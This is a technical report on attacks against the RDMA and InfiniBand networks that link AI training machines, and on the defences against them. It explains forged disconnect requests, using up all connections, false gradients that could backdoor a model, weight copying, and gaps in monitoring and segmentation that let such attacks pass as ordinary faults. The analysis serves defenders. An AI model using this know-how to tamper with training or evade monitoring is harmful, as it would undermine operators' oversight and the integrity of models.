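Programs that use the RDMA connection manager end a connection by sending a request that contains two secret keys. The Linux kernel derived these keys from one random number and a counter, so consecutive keys were very similar. A tool running under an ordinary user account found the keys within an hour. A forged request signals to the program that the other side has disconnected. This does not break the connection itself, but the storage programs responded by closing it. The attack worked even when IPsec protected the traffic.

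NCCL does not use the connection manager, so this attack should not affect the connections that carry gradients. It could still cut a training machine off from network disks that hold training data or checkpoints.

#### Using up all connections

Card drivers limited the number of open RDMA connections per machine, not per user. Taranov and colleagues used an ordinary account to open connections until they reached the limit. Then neither other users' programs nor the operating system could open any more. A training job could probably continue on its existing connections, but it might fail when it needed a new one, for example when restarting after a fault. Linux can limit each user's connections separately, but the team found that few administrators knew about this feature.

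#### Telling an attack from a fault

Operators notice a stopped job quickly, but they may not realise that somebody stopped it on purpose. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues estimate, engineers on the largest jobs deal with interruptions all day. An attacker on a member node could pass off only a few attacks as ordinary failures, because operators would eventually remove a machine that kept failing. An attacker who sends false congestion notices from another machine can target a different machine each time, so the operator might replace several healthy machines before suspecting an attack.

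### Comparing the outcomes

An attacker who wants full control of a machine may not need the fabric at all, since an open RPC port lets a caller run code. The table compares that with the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Who could cause it | Would the operator notice? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen change to the model | A member node, or in principle a link observer who can alter traffic | Perhaps never, if the loss stays normal | Experiments with small models in decentralised training |
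| Random damage to the model | The same attackers, and possibly a local user or co-tenant who can forge packets | Large errors quickly, small ones perhaps not | Hardware faults in real jobs, and deliberate errors in small models |
| A stopped or slowed job | All of these, and a network outsider who can reach the start-up ports | Yes, but it may look like a fault | Hardware failures in real jobs, and attacks on storage and benchmark traffic |
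| Control of a machine | Anyone who can reach an open RPC port | Only by monitoring the machine itself, not the training results | Reports on PyTorch's software |

Random damage and stoppages have affected real large-scale training jobs, but the documented cases were accidents. None of these studies describes an attacker causing any of the four outcomes on a production training cluster. The least certain claim is that one compromised machine could plant a backdoor in a very large model during pre-training. The successful experiments used fine-tuning, which involves far fewer steps and less data, and later training might weaken a backdoor planted early.

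An intruder with administrator rights on a training machine may have easier ways to change the model, such as altering the training data, the program or a saved checkpoint. Those methods leave altered files that an investigator could compare with clean copies. If the intruder instead sends false gradients or weights over the fabric, the input files stay unchanged, and the next checkpoint would contain the damage as if it were a normal result of training.

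## Why are these fabrics rarely segmented or monitored?

Operators usually keep a training fabric separate from the office network and the internet. Inside the fabric, they often let machines reach one another freely, and they monitor for broken hardware more than for intruders. InfiniBand came into use in organisations that trusted their own users, it has many unfamiliar security settings, and RDMA traffic bypasses the points where ordinary monitoring tools collect data. Performance concerns explain the lack of inspection well, but not the lack of segmentation, because network cards and switches already compare partition labels in hardware.

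### A network for colleagues

InfiniBand's designers had in mind single-organisation networks, where the operator checks users when they log in and then largely leaves them and their programs alone.

Official guidance still reflects this approach. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft that adapts the US government's general security controls to supercomputers, treats the connections that a job opens between its own processes as authorised internal connections. It requires users to provide a second factor, such as a code from a phone, when they enter the system, but not when they then move between machines under the same identity.

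Guo and colleagues observe that supercomputer users may value security only as long as it does not slow their research, and that most systems put their resources into performance instead of security tools. They also warn that, depending on the configuration, someone with administrator rights on one compute node may effectively have them on all nodes. In those configurations, segmenting the fabric would do little to contain an intruder, so operators have less reason to do it.

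### Who knows how to secure InfiniBand?

Public documentation was so limited that Oracle joined the InfiniBand Trade Association to get the specifications. A small cloud company is unlikely to do the same.

NVIDIA similarly attributes the underuse of its security features, which it acknowledged in June 2026, to fewer people understanding InfiniBand than Ethernet. It gave no figures and was introducing a product it said would fix the problem. Still, a vendor has little to gain from admitting that its customers leave security features off, and Oracle's experience is consistent with NVIDIA's account. NVIDIA now offers detailed guidelines and a set-up runbook, so a lack of documentation explains the state of older fabrics better than that of new ones.

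Unfamiliarity with InfiniBand cannot be the whole explanation, because Nanos and colleagues also found front-end networks with no virtual LANs, which are among the best-known tools in Ethernet networking.

### Why permissive mistakes last

NVIDIA's strictest security profile sets at least nine kinds of key, and providers may not take the time to set them all by hand. When Nanos and colleagues tested providers, one blamed a missing management key on the rush to hand over the machines.

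Time pressure matters more because some mistakes are hard to notice. Customers complain within minutes when a partition is too strict, because their jobs won't run, but they see no sign of one that is too loose, because their jobs still run at full speed. The same cluster had both kinds of fault, and the provider had to correct the InfiniBand configuration before the performance tests could start. A customer who ran no security tests might have noticed only the fault that blocked traffic.

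Faults that remain after the handover are harder to correct. NIST notes in its draft that computing jobs may run for longer than an organisation allows for installing security updates. An operator who finds a missing key during a long training run must similarly choose between fixing it immediately, at some risk to the job, and waiting.

### Does segmentation get in the way of scheduling?

A scheduler such as Slurm gives each job whatever suitable machines are free, so the machines a team uses change from job to job. To give every job its own partition, the operator's software would have to rewrite tables on cards and switches whenever a job started, ended or replaced a machine. Oracle automates such changes, but it makes them when a customer rents or returns a machine, which is typically less often than jobs start. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues estimate for 100,000 GPUs,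 replacements alone could require about 80 changes a day.

The operator could instead give each team a fixed partition. Suppose two teams get 500 machines each. If one needs 600 for a job while the other is using only 300, the job cannot start even though the cluster has enough free machines. One big partition avoids this problem, which matters because idle GPUs are expensive.

This argument rests on how schedulers and partitions work, not on operators' accounts of their decisions. It also applies mainly to partitions that people maintain by hand. Guo and colleagues point out that software-defined networking, in which a program configures the network, can put each multi-machine job in its own isolated zone, which they describe as finer separation than traditional supercomputers have.

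### Kubernetes policies and RDMA interfaces

Some operators may believe they have segmented a cluster when they have not. A Kubernetes network policy specifies which pods (groups of containers that run together) may exchange traffic. A policy that allows only traffic within one job looks like complete isolation.

Standard network policies work only on a cluster's default network interface, according to KubeVirt, a project for running virtual machines on Kubernetes. RDMA cards usually connect through a different one. NVIDIA's *Deploy SR-IOV Network with RDMA*, a set-up guide for cards that can present themselves as several virtual cards, adds a secondary network using Multus, software that gives pods extra interfaces. NVIDIA says its Network Operator, a tool for enabling RDMA in Kubernetes, also manages secondary network components. In a cluster built this way, a network policy could control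 the messages that ranks exchange over the default interface at start-up, but not the gradients they send over RDMA.

Kubernetes developers have created a separate type of rule, MultiNetworkPolicy, for secondary networks. Red Hat's guide to OpenShift, its commercial version of Kubernetes, lists this type apart from the ordinary kind, so an administrator has to know that both exist.

Even a rule of the right type may not stop RDMA. RDMA packets bypass the operating system, so a rule enforced there cannot block them. The network card or the switch has to enforce it. An administrator can check by testing whether an RDMA connection between two supposedly separate pods fails. A failed ping does not show that RDMA is blocked, because ping uses the ordinary network path.

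### What the operating system cannot see

RDMA packets bypass the operating system, so firewalls, capture tools and logs on the machine normally miss them. Guo and colleagues warn that this bypass also removes the protections of the operating system's core, the kernel, such as SELinux, a part of Linux that restricts what each program may do.

In the sixteen-rank job from earlier, a firewall on machine B could block the TCP connection over which rank 7 and rank 8 exchange their cards' details. Once the cards have connected, the traffic between them bypasses the firewall. An administrator running an ordinary capture tool on B would see start-up and monitoring messages but no gradients. Some cards can copy RDMA packets to such a tool, but someone has to enable this, and an intruder with administrator rights could disable it.

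Monitoring in the switches would also cover requests that a GPU issues itself, and an intruder on a training machine does not control the switches. Both are part of the appeal of Xing and Hsu's switch-based approach. But switches carry the traffic of many machines, so a monitor there would have to handle more traffic than one on a single machine.

### How much traffic would full inspection involve?

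A current training machine may have eight network cards that each send up to 400 gigabits per second. The table shows how much traffic a monitoring system would have to handle if every card sent at full speed. It counts only outgoing traffic, because including incoming traffic would count each packet twice.

| | One card | One machine | A thousand machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per second | 400 gigabits | 3.2 terabits | 3.2 petabits |
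| Bytes per second | 50 gigabytes | 400 gigabytes | 400 terabytes |
| Packets per second, at 4,096 bytes each | 12 million | 98 million | 98 billion |
| Storage for one day | 4.3 petabytes | 35 petabytes | 35 exabytes |

A thousand machines have 8,000 network cards. To copy all their traffic for inspection, the operator would need roughly another 8,000 ports of the same speed, plus computers to read the copies. Recording only the first 64 bytes of each packet would cut the volume by a factor of 64, but a single machine would still produce about 540 terabytes a day.

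Real jobs send much less than this on average, because GPUs spend part of each step computing. A card in the middle of A.X K2's pipeline probably carried around 100 gigabytes of activations, weights and gradients, in and out, during a step of about 50 seconds. That is about 2% of what a 400-gigabit card could carry in that time. Jobs with full sharding send far more. In either case the traffic comes in bursts, so a monitor built for the average would miss packets at the busiest moments.

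Sampling packets takes less processing than inspecting all of them. If switches copied the header of one packet in 10,000, a machine at full speed would produce fewer than 10,000 headers per second, which an ordinary computer can process. The fastest guessing attack that Taranov and colleagues tested sent 16.8 million forged packets, so about 1,700 of them would appear in the sample. A single forged packet would have a one in 10,000 chance of appearing, so sampling would probably miss an attacker who already knows the right numbers and doesn't need to guess.

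### Port scans

Security teams also look for exposed services by scanning, which means trying to connect to each machine's ports and recording which ones respond. In its draft, NIST advises operators to limit the load that scans place on supercomputers. It warns that inventory scans from outside can slow the system or give wrong results, and suggests running them when machines are idle. It adds that scanning one machine may be enough where many are identical.

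TCPStore and RPC ports are open only while a job is running, so a scan of an idle machine won't find them. A team that scans one idle machine could report a clean result for a cluster that exposes thousands of ports during training. Scanning one machine is a sensible way to find outdated software, but it would also miss an intruder's changes to any other machine.

A scan could in principle disturb a job that is starting. If the scanner sends the wrong magic value to a port where NCCL is listening, NCCL should drop the connection and keep waiting. A scanner that connects and sends nothing is harder to handle, because the process might wait for a message that never comes. This risk is inferred from the design, not from a reported incident, but it gives a cautious operator a reason to exempt training machines from scans.

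The operator can reduce the conflict by restricting the ports NCCL uses. NVIDIA describes a Linux setting for this and gives 50000 to 51000 as an example. A scanner can then skip that range, and a firewall can reserve it for the job's own machines. The setting also affects other programs, so too narrow a range could leave a busy machine short of ports.

### NIST's view of the trade-off

Guo and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the available security tools for supercomputers were inadequate and that standards and guidelines were lacking. Many tools are designed for a single laptop or server, and their makers often do not know how supercomputers work, so operators write their own. Guo and colleagues recommend managing the effect on performance by measuring how much each tool slows the system, applying different rules to different kinds of machine, and including security in the original design,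 because tools added later tend to slow the system more.

The 2025 draft overlay turns this into specific advice. It covers 288 controls and adds guidance or discussion to 60 of them. On encrypting traffic inside the system, NIST says that this "may not be practical at this time" and accepts, as an alternative, a private network that outside traffic cannot reach. It expects that better hardware and software may make encryption practical. A private network helps against a network outsider but does not stop a member node or a link observer.

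NIST also warns that the large data flows into and out of a supercomputer can overwhelm standard monitoring tools, and that operators may need special arrangements to monitor internal networks without harming performance. For connections that cross the system's boundary, one option in the draft is to inspect a copy of the traffic while the original passes without delay.

NIST ranks administrators' machines first for logging, login machines second, and storage and computing machines last. That order makes sense with a limited budget, since an intruder on an administrator's machine can do the most damage. It also means operators keep the fewest records on the machines that hold the weights during training. Some of those machines have no local disk, so they cannot store logs if the central logging service fails.

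NIST released the final overlay (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) in May 2026, and it again adapts 60 controls. Most of the people who wrote it work at organisations with large computing programmes, such as Los Alamos National Laboratory and NASA, so they know the practical limits well but may accept their field's habits more readily than outsiders would. The overlay starts from the government's controls for systems of moderate impact, and the draft says that a system shared by several tenants may need its own overlay. It is therefore a minimum for a laboratory with very valuable weights or a cloud that rents to strangers.

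### The alerts that exist

InfiniBand fabrics do produce monitoring data. NVIDIA explains that agents on each device send alerts, called traps, about events such as protocol violations, unexpected restarts and changes to the network's layout. Switches also notify the subnet manager when they drop a packet because of a wrong partition key, and Oracle has set up alarms on these notices so that staff can investigate. Ports also count data and errors.

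| Event | Likely sign |
|---|---|
| A machine sends packets with a forbidden partition label | The switch drops them and sends a trap |
| A machine tries to change a device's settings with the wrong management key | A trap, if the operator has set a key |
| A card moves to another port | A trap about the changed layout |
| Somebody guesses a memory key wrongly | The connection usually fails, which looks like a fault |
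| A member node sends false gradients | None, because their size and destination are normal |
| A member node keeps a copy of the weights it receives | None |
| Somebody taps a cable | Perhaps a short interruption while they install the tap |

The most useful of these alerts depend on segmentation, so operators with unsegmented fabrics, who most need a warning, are the least likely to get one. A switch reports a packet's label as a violation only if the operator has forbidden that label. If all customers are full members of the default partition, packets from one customer to another carry a valid label and cause no alert. Likewise, a device without a management key cannot report that someone used the wrong key.

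Alerts can also be too frequent. A very large job has failures every day, and many of them would cause restarts or layout changes that trigger traps. Staff would need a way to pick out the rare alert with a different cause.

Continuous Security Verification, the NVIDIA tool that scores a fabric's configuration, also analyses logs and suggests how to fix each problem. It could detect a missing key before an attacker does. In NVIDIA's demonstration, an administrator opens a page and runs a report, so an operator who wants continuous checks must arrange for the report to be run repeatedly. Checking settings also does not reveal what a correctly configured machine is sending.

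#### Could unusual traffic stand out?

Training traffic may be easier to monitor than office network traffic because it is repetitive. In every step, the same ranks exchange roughly the same amounts of data in the same order. Without reading the gradients, a monitoring system could record which cards communicate and how much they send, then flag a new connection or an unexplained change in volume.

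A co-tenant who reached the job through a misconfigured partition would appear as a new source of traffic. An intruder who used the fabric to send weights to another machine at one gigabit per second would raise the average outgoing traffic of the A.X K2 card described above by roughly an eighth. Sending the weights more slowly, or over the front-end network, would be harder to notice on the fabric.

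The traffic pattern is also less regular in some jobs. In a mixture-of-experts model, the amount of data each GPU receives depends on which experts the router chooses. In reinforcement learning, some attempts take much longer than others. Replacement machines add new connections in any job, so the monitoring system would have to get the list of expected connections from the scheduler.

The attacks that most affect the model would not change the traffic pattern. In the four-GPU example, rank 3's false −16 takes up as much space as its correct 4 and travels to the same neighbour at the same time. Detecting it requires examining the numbers themselves, as Dolatabadi and colleagues' trusted machines did for messages between pipeline stages. Traffic monitoring is more promising against intruders from outside the job than against a member node.

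### Is "rarely" the right word?

The 2024 guide by Guo and colleagues describes separate physical networks for management, computing and other purposes as common, so it is wrong to say that fabrics are rarely segmented from other networks. Oracle's design shows that a provider can also separate customers within a fabric. The evidence suggests that this second kind of separation is often done badly, but it consists of a statement by NVIDIA, without figures, that the features are underused, and a few faulty clusters described by Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. None of these sources gives the number of fabrics with working partitions.

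The claim that these fabrics are rarely segmented or monitored is most accurate within a single customer's partition or a single job, where machines normally share one label and can all reach each other. Even there, it is inferred from how partitions and schedulers work, not from a survey of operators.

Operators do monitor their fabrics for faults, because a failed link can stop an expensive job. They probably rarely inspect traffic for signs of an attack, given that it bypasses the operating system, there is a lot of it, and NIST gives low priority to logs from compute nodes. However, AI laboratories seldom publish how they monitor their networks, and some may do considerably more than the public guidance asks.

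## Which defences exist, what does each stop, and what does it cost?

Several methods can encrypt or authenticate RDMA traffic, and both Google's network cards and a university prototype have encrypted 100 gigabits per second without slowing down. It is less certain how much these methods would slow training, because current training machines often have 400-gigabit cards, and the tests described below used slower cards and other kinds of traffic. Which attackers a method stops depends mostly on who holds the keys. Encrypting a link does not stop a local user whose packets travel over the same link, and no encryption stops a member node that holds the keys legitimately.

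### Why ordinary encryption misses RDMA

Programs usually encrypt network traffic with TLS, and operating systems can do it with IPsec. Both normally work in software on the machine's processor, which RDMA bypasses. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) points out that RDMA traffic crosses the network unencrypted even where the operator has turned on encryption for everything else.

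A program could encrypt its data before passing it to the network card, but this is slow. In a test reported in *RoCE BALBOA*, a 16-core server processor with built-in support for AES, the most widely used encryption standard, filled only a small part of a 100-gigabit link. An earlier version of *RoCE BALBOA* reports about 3,600 megabytes per second (29 gigabits per second) for very large transfers, and attributes part of the gap to how the test started the processor's work.

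Software encryption has other problems besides speed. *sRDMA* (Taranov, 2021) explains that the receiving network card writes data to memory before any program can check it, so a program cannot stop somebody from recording an encrypted packet and sending it again. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU would also have to decrypt the partial sum, add its own gradient and encrypt the result before passing it on. Most designs therefore put the encryption in the network card or the switch.

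### MACsec encrypts one link at a time

MACsec is a standard for encrypting and authenticating Ethernet traffic between two neighbouring devices, such as a machine and its switch. Both devices hold the keys. Someone who taps the cable sees little more than the Ethernet addresses and the size and timing of the packets, and the receiving device detects any change to the packets.

MACsec also encrypts the IP addresses that a router needs to forward a packet. On a routed RoCE v2 fabric, each router therefore has to decrypt the packet and encrypt it again for the next link, so an intruder who controls a router can read all the traffic passing through it. MACsec still suits the long links between buildings, where a tap is most plausible, because the operator can turn it on at the two ends without changing the training machines. It does not work on InfiniBand.

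Inavolu and Hasan built a prototype that applies MACsec to RDMA inside a DPU, a programmable network card with its own processor. The card encrypts each RoCE v2 packet just before sending it, and the training program needs no changes. A Kubernetes job can request a machine whose card supports both RDMA and MACsec, and the scheduler places the job on one.

Inavolu and Hasan say the encryption runs at full line rate but give no measurements. Their prototype builds the RDMA packets in software on the DPU and copies the data between the DPU and the host, so it would probably be slower than an ordinary RDMA card even if the encryption does run at line rate.

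### IPsec encrypts traffic between two machines

IPsec protects a packet all the way from one machine to the other, so the switches in between cannot read it. Software on the two machines negotiates the keys and installs them in the network cards, which do the encryption. Mellanox offered this for RoCE from 2020 with its ConnectX-6 Dx card.

According to Taranov, IPsec does not support native InfiniBand, and its rules apply to a remote IP address, not to a single RDMA connection. Because the rules apply per address, Taranov and colleagues' later forgery from an ordinary user account still worked over IPsec.

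Published speeds for encrypted traffic vary widely. *Securing InfiniBand Networks with the Bluefield-2 Data Processing Unit* (2022) measured nearly 16 gigabits per second through an IPsec tunnel on NVIDIA's BlueField-2, even though the card's hardware did the encryption. Another test of the same model reached nearly 86 gigabits per second with encrypted RoCE v2 traffic. The difference suggests that configuration matters a great deal, so an operator should measure the exact set-up that the job will use.

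IPsec can also be difficult to turn on, even when a card has encryption hardware. *RoCE BALBOA* describes a failed attempt to compare its encryption with that of NVIDIA's newer BlueField-3. The documented method used a tunnel and a modified version of strongSwan, an open-source program that negotiates IPsec keys. The researchers could not build the modified version, and when they asked for help on NVIDIA's forum, they were only referred to paid support. The paper also reports no evidence that any documented BlueField-3 configuration encrypts each RDMA connection separately. A large customer with a support contract might do better.

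### PSP and Ultra Ethernet

Google designed PSP to encrypt a very large number of connections, each with its own key, in its data centres, and published it in 2022. *RoCE BALBOA* describes PSP as already in production use.

Suppose rank 7 on machine A wants to send gradients to rank 8 on machine B using PSP:

1. B's card has a master key, which never leaves the card. It chooses a number for the new connection and calculates the connection's key from that number and the master key.
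2. B sends the number and the connection key to A through a channel that is already encrypted.
3. A's card encrypts and authenticates each packet with the connection key and includes the number, unencrypted, in the packet.
4. When the packet arrives, B's card uses the number to calculate the key again, then checks and decrypts the packet.

B's card does not have to store a key for every incoming connection, which saves memory when thousands of machines connect to it.

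Separate keys can stop a local user from posing as another user's program, but only if B's card checks that the key belongs to the queue pair named in the packet. Otherwise, the local user could open a legitimate connection and use its key to send packets to another user's queue pair. PSP encrypts packets but does not define how RDMA works, so this check depends on the card.

Ultra Ethernet is an industry standard for AI and supercomputer networks, first published in June 2025, that uses its own transport protocol instead of RoCE's. Its optional security layer takes a different approach to the number of keys by grouping machines, such as all those in one job, and deriving their encryption keys from a shared secret.

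A new machine can then join without negotiating a separate key with each of the others. The encryption keeps out machines from other groups but gives members little protection from each other, because a machine that has the group's secret may be able to derive the keys that other members use. NCCL's TLS option has a similar drawback.

### Encryption built in by a cloud provider

Some cloud companies design their own network cards and can encrypt traffic without any work by the customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says that many of its machine types automatically encrypt traffic between machines. Its network cards hold the keys and do the encryption. AWS says this has no effect on network performance, but that is the company's own claim rather than an independent measurement.

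AWS connects training machines through its Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), which bypasses the operating system as RDMA does but uses AWS's own transport protocol. AWS's general statement about encrypting traffic between machines might not apply to every machine type or path, so a customer with a strict encryption requirement should ask AWS to confirm that it covers EFA traffic on the machines they rent. The customer must also trust AWS with the keys. If AWS encrypts traffic per machine, two users of the same machine are as hard to tell apart as with IPsec.

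Google has replaced the RDMA protocol with its own. *1RMA* (Singhvi, Akella and colleagues, 2020) describes a network card in Google's production data centres that encrypts 100 gigabits and handles 100 million operations each second. *1RMA* also reports that changing the encryption keys causes minimal disruption. The figures come from Google, but they are for a card in real use. They show that encryption at full speed was practical in 2020 for a company that could design its own card and protocol. An operator with ordinary RoCE or InfiniBand cards cannot adopt this design through a software update.

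### Research designs that keep existing RDMA

#### sRDMA

sRDMA, which Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2020), in *sRDMA*, proposed, adds authentication and optional encryption to each RDMA connection. It works with both InfiniBand and RoCE. The application gives the card a secret key for each queue pair, so the receiver can verify that a packet belongs to a particular connection. A local user without the key cannot forge packets, even from the same machine.

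To detect copied packets, the receiver needs a number that is never used twice with the same key. RDMA's 24-bit sequence number repeats after about 80 milliseconds on a card that sends 200 million packets per second. sRDMA therefore has both ends keep a 64-bit count but send only its last 24 bits, and the receiver works out the rest from earlier packets. At the same rate, the 64-bit count would take almost 3,000 years to repeat.

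According to Taranov, sRDMA adds a 16-byte header to each packet, compared with 32 bytes for IPsec. Each connection also needs a 16-byte key and a 10-byte counter in the network card's memory. To save memory, the card can store one key for a whole protection domain and derive each connection's key from it.

The team built sRDMA on a programmable Broadcom card with eight processor cores. Each packet had to pass through these cores at both ends. A manufacturer would probably have to build the design into the card's hardware before a large training cluster could use it.

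#### BALBOA

The prototype in *RoCE BALBOA* encrypts in hardware, on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits can be reprogrammed), and works with ordinary RoCE cards and switches. In the team's tests on a research cluster with a 100-gigabit network, encryption added 44 nanoseconds and did not reduce throughput. The encryption used about 5% of the chip's logic and an estimated 0.36 watts.

However, the prototype encrypts without authenticating. It uses AES in counter mode, which combines the data with a stream of pseudorandom bits, so flipping a bit of the encrypted packet flips the same bit of the decrypted data. In the four-GPU example from the start, an attacker who knew where the sign bit was could turn rank 0's 1 into −1 without the key, and every rank would get 8 instead of 10 as the first total. The attacker could then recalculate the packet's checksum.

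An encryption mode that also authenticates, such as AES-GCM, would prevent this. It would need more hardware and a tag in each packet, so the 44 nanoseconds and 0.36 watts do not cover the full overhead of protection.

Protecting the keys is also harder than encrypting the packets. The earlier version proposes that two machines exchange the AES key when they set up their connection over TCP, then keep it on the card. If that TCP connection were unencrypted, as NCCL's are by default, an observer could copy the key and decrypt all the traffic that followed.

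*RoCE BALBOA* also includes a small neural network that inspects incoming packets for hidden programs. It detected 98% of payloads that were entirely malware and 89% of those that were partly malware, without slowing the traffic. The designers trained it to distinguish malware from spreadsheets, images and text. False gradients contain no program, so this kind of inspection would not find them.

#### AES in a switch

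Bångsbo and colleagues put the encryption in a programmable Tofino switch instead, so that one device could protect several machines with ordinary network cards. An administrator's script loads the key into the switch. The switch has no encryption hardware, so it looks up precomputed values in tables and sends each packet through itself ten times for every 16 bytes of data.

With 128 bytes of data per packet, the switch encrypted 1.9 gigabits per second, while unencrypted RDMA on the same 40-gigabit cards reached 37.2. With 256 bytes, the switch lost at least 18% of the packets even at very low speed, and a version for 384 bytes would not compile. Training jobs often use packets of 4,096 bytes, and each would need 2,560 passes.

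The protection is also weak. The link from the sending machine to the switch stays unencrypted, and the design does not address altered or copied packets. It uses a mode of AES in which identical 16-byte blocks produce identical ciphertext, so an observer could recognise long runs of zeros in a gradient. Bångsbo and colleagues describe the design as viable for production, but its speed and packet sizes alone make that doubtful for a training fabric. They note that Intel has been phasing out the Tofino switch since 2025.

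#### Bedrock

*Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, authenticates packets without cryptography by using the network's layout as evidence of who sent them. If a packet has machine A's source address but enters the switch through machine C's port, the switch drops it. This works because C's administrator can change C's address but not the port its cable leads to.

Two users of one machine share a port, so Bedrock also adds a step when a program sets up a queue pair. In the tests, this blocked a local user from impersonating another user's connection, an attack that IPsec did not stop. Bedrock can also stop one user from taking all the available connections. An attacker used up more than 20,000 queue pairs in 80 seconds without Bedrock, but could not exceed the limit of 1,000 with it.

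Bedrock would also help operators investigate a suspected theft. The switch records each request's queue pair, memory address and type, but not the data, and sends the records to a separate server. The operator could then see which machines had read or written which memory. RDMA cards do not normally keep such records.

Running the checks on a switch slowed traffic only slightly. On 25-gigabit cards, requests in a standard database benchmark took 3.2% longer on average, and throughput fell by 1.0%. Setting up a connection took 7.11 milliseconds instead of 7.04. When Xing and colleagues ran the same checks on a programmable network card, performance fell by up to 53%.

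Bedrock depends on the network being trustworthy. It encrypts nothing, so it does not protect against someone who taps a cable or takes over a switch. Its main version runs on a Tofino switch, so an operator would have to port it to different hardware.

### Where the keys are and what they prove

| Method | Where the keys are | What the receiver can verify |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | In the devices at both ends of a link | The neighbouring device |
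| IPsec | In both machines' cards, installed by system software | The machine |
| PSP | In the sender's card, while the receiver's card recalculates them | The connection, if the card ties the key to a queue pair |
| Ultra Ethernet security | In the machines of a group | Membership of the group |
| AWS's built-in encryption | In AWS's cards | Traffic from another AWS machine |
| sRDMA | In both machines' cards, installed by the application | The connection |
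| *RoCE BALBOA* | In both machines' cards | Nothing, because it only encrypts |
| AES in a switch | In the switch and the receiving machine | Nothing, because it only encrypts |
| Bedrock | No keys | The sender's place in the network |

None of these methods verifies that a process holds the rank it claims. A separate key for each connection comes closest, but the job still has to give each process the right key.

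### What would encryption cost a training job?

The delay from encrypting data in the network card would hardly matter. In a ring all-reduce with 1,000 GPUs, data make 1,998 hops. If encrypting and decrypting each took 44 nanoseconds, as in *RoCE BALBOA*, the exchange would take about 0.2 milliseconds longer, compared with about 50 seconds for a training step of A.X K2.

The extra bytes would not matter much either. With packets of 4,096 bytes, a 32-byte header adds 0.8% to the traffic. For the small model whose GPUs each send 448 megabytes per update, that is another 3.5 megabytes.

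The number of bits that a card can encrypt per second is more important. The table shows how long those 448 megabytes would take to send at the speeds measured in each test:

| Method and set-up | Speed | Time to send 448 MB |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption, 400-gigabit card | 400 gigabits per second | 0.009 seconds |
| 1RMA, Google's production card (Google's figure) | 100 gigabits per second | 0.04 seconds |
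| *RoCE BALBOA*, FPGA card | 100 gigabits per second | 0.04 seconds |
| IPsec on BlueField-2, slower test | 16 gigabits per second | 0.22 seconds |
| AES in a Tofino switch | 1.9 gigabits per second | 1.9 seconds |

The first row is for a newer card, so comparing it with the others does not show how much encryption slows a network. 1RMA and *RoCE BALBOA* encrypted at the full speed of their 100-gigabit networks. A newer card with faster encryption hardware might do the same at 400 gigabits per second, but we cannot confirm that from these tests.

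Some jobs could use a slower card with little delay. In A.X K2's layout, a card carried roughly 50 gigabytes in each direction per step, which takes one second at 400 gigabits per second and four seconds at 100. Dropping from 400 to 100 would make the step only about 6% longer, even if none of the transfer overlapped with computing. At 16 gigabits per second, the transfer would take 25 seconds, or half the step. A job with full sharding would slow down noticeably with a smaller drop in card speed.

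Operators also have to issue and replace keys, and find out why encrypted connections fail. On a cluster that replaces machines many times a day, this work might be a bigger burden than the encryption.

### Confidential computing across several GPUs

Confidential computing tries to protect data from a person who controls the machine at either end of a connection, which network encryption does not do. The job runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so the administrator of the physical machine cannot read it. Before the job receives any secrets, the processor and the GPU produce signed reports of their hardware and software, a process called attestation. The owner of the model can then withhold the keys if something in the reports is wrong.

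A job on several GPUs also sends data over NVLink. According to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, the multi-GPU mode of the Hopper generation did not encrypt NVLink. The newer Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts and decrypts this traffic, reportedly at close to full speed, though the discussion gives no measurements. One user reported that the encryption worked on machines with eight B200 GPUs after a driver update.

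Without such hardware, protecting traffic between GPUs can slow training severely. In January 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California reported on data-parallel training with four GPUs in confidential mode. Each stage of the ring all-reduce had to encrypt and authenticate its data. A training step took eight times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case. The experiment predates working NVLink encryption on Blackwell, so it shows why the hardware is needed but doesn't measure the slowdown on the newest GPUs.

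#### Does the protection reach other machines?

NVLink encryption covers only the GPUs that NVLink connects, which is eight in many Blackwell machines. NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its next generation, Vera Rubin, would extend confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. A larger job still has to send gradients between racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet.

RDMA is hard to combine with protected memory, because letting an untrusted network card read and write that memory directly would defeat the protection. Software can instead encrypt the data and copy it to unprotected memory for the card to send, but this loses much of RDMA's speed.

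A faster solution needs a card that the virtual machine can verify before giving it access, and encryption between the two cards. The TDISP industry standard covers the verification, and PSP or IPsec could provide the encryption. A buyer should ask whether a "confidential" cluster protects traffic between machines, because encrypted NVLink alone does not.

### Which attacker does each defence stop?

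| Defence | Network outsider | Local user | Member node | Co-tenant | Link observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Yes, if it covers the start-up ports | No | No | Yes, if set up correctly | No |
| NCCL's TLS option | Only at NCCL's ports | Only at NCCL's ports | No | Only at NCCL's ports | Only for NCCL's TCP traffic |
| MACsec | No | No | No | Only with segmentation | On the cable, but not inside a router |
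| IPsec | Yes, if its rules cover the start-up ports | No | Only limits it to its own connections | Yes | Yes |
| PSP or sRDMA, one key per connection | No, because start-up ports stay open | Yes, if the card ties each key to its queue pair | Only limits it to its own connections | Yes | Yes |
| Ultra Ethernet security, one secret per group | No, because start-up ports stay open | Only if the machine controls who can use the keys | No | Yes, if in another group | Yes |
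| Bedrock | No | Yes, in the tests | Only limits and records its requests | Yes | No |
| Confidential computing with encrypted NVLink | No | Cannot read protected memory | Only if the attacker is outside the protected virtual machine | Not on the fabric | Only on NVLink |

"Yes" means the defence should stop the attacker from reading or forging the job's traffic, but not necessarily from interrupting the job. A link observer can still cut or discard encrypted traffic, and a machine that can reach a card may still be able to flood it.

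MACsec and IPsec don't stop a local user, because the machine encrypts every user's packets in the same way. The simplest remedy is to run a training job on machines that no one else uses. On a shared machine, the operator needs keys for each connection or virtual network cards that keep users apart.

Encryption can at best limit the damage from a compromised member node. If each pair of machines has its own key, a compromised machine cannot read what two others send each other or pose as one of them. But it still receives the weights the job sends it, and the other machines still accept its gradients. In the earlier example, rank 3 would encrypt its false −16 with a valid key, and the receiver would decrypt and add it as usual.

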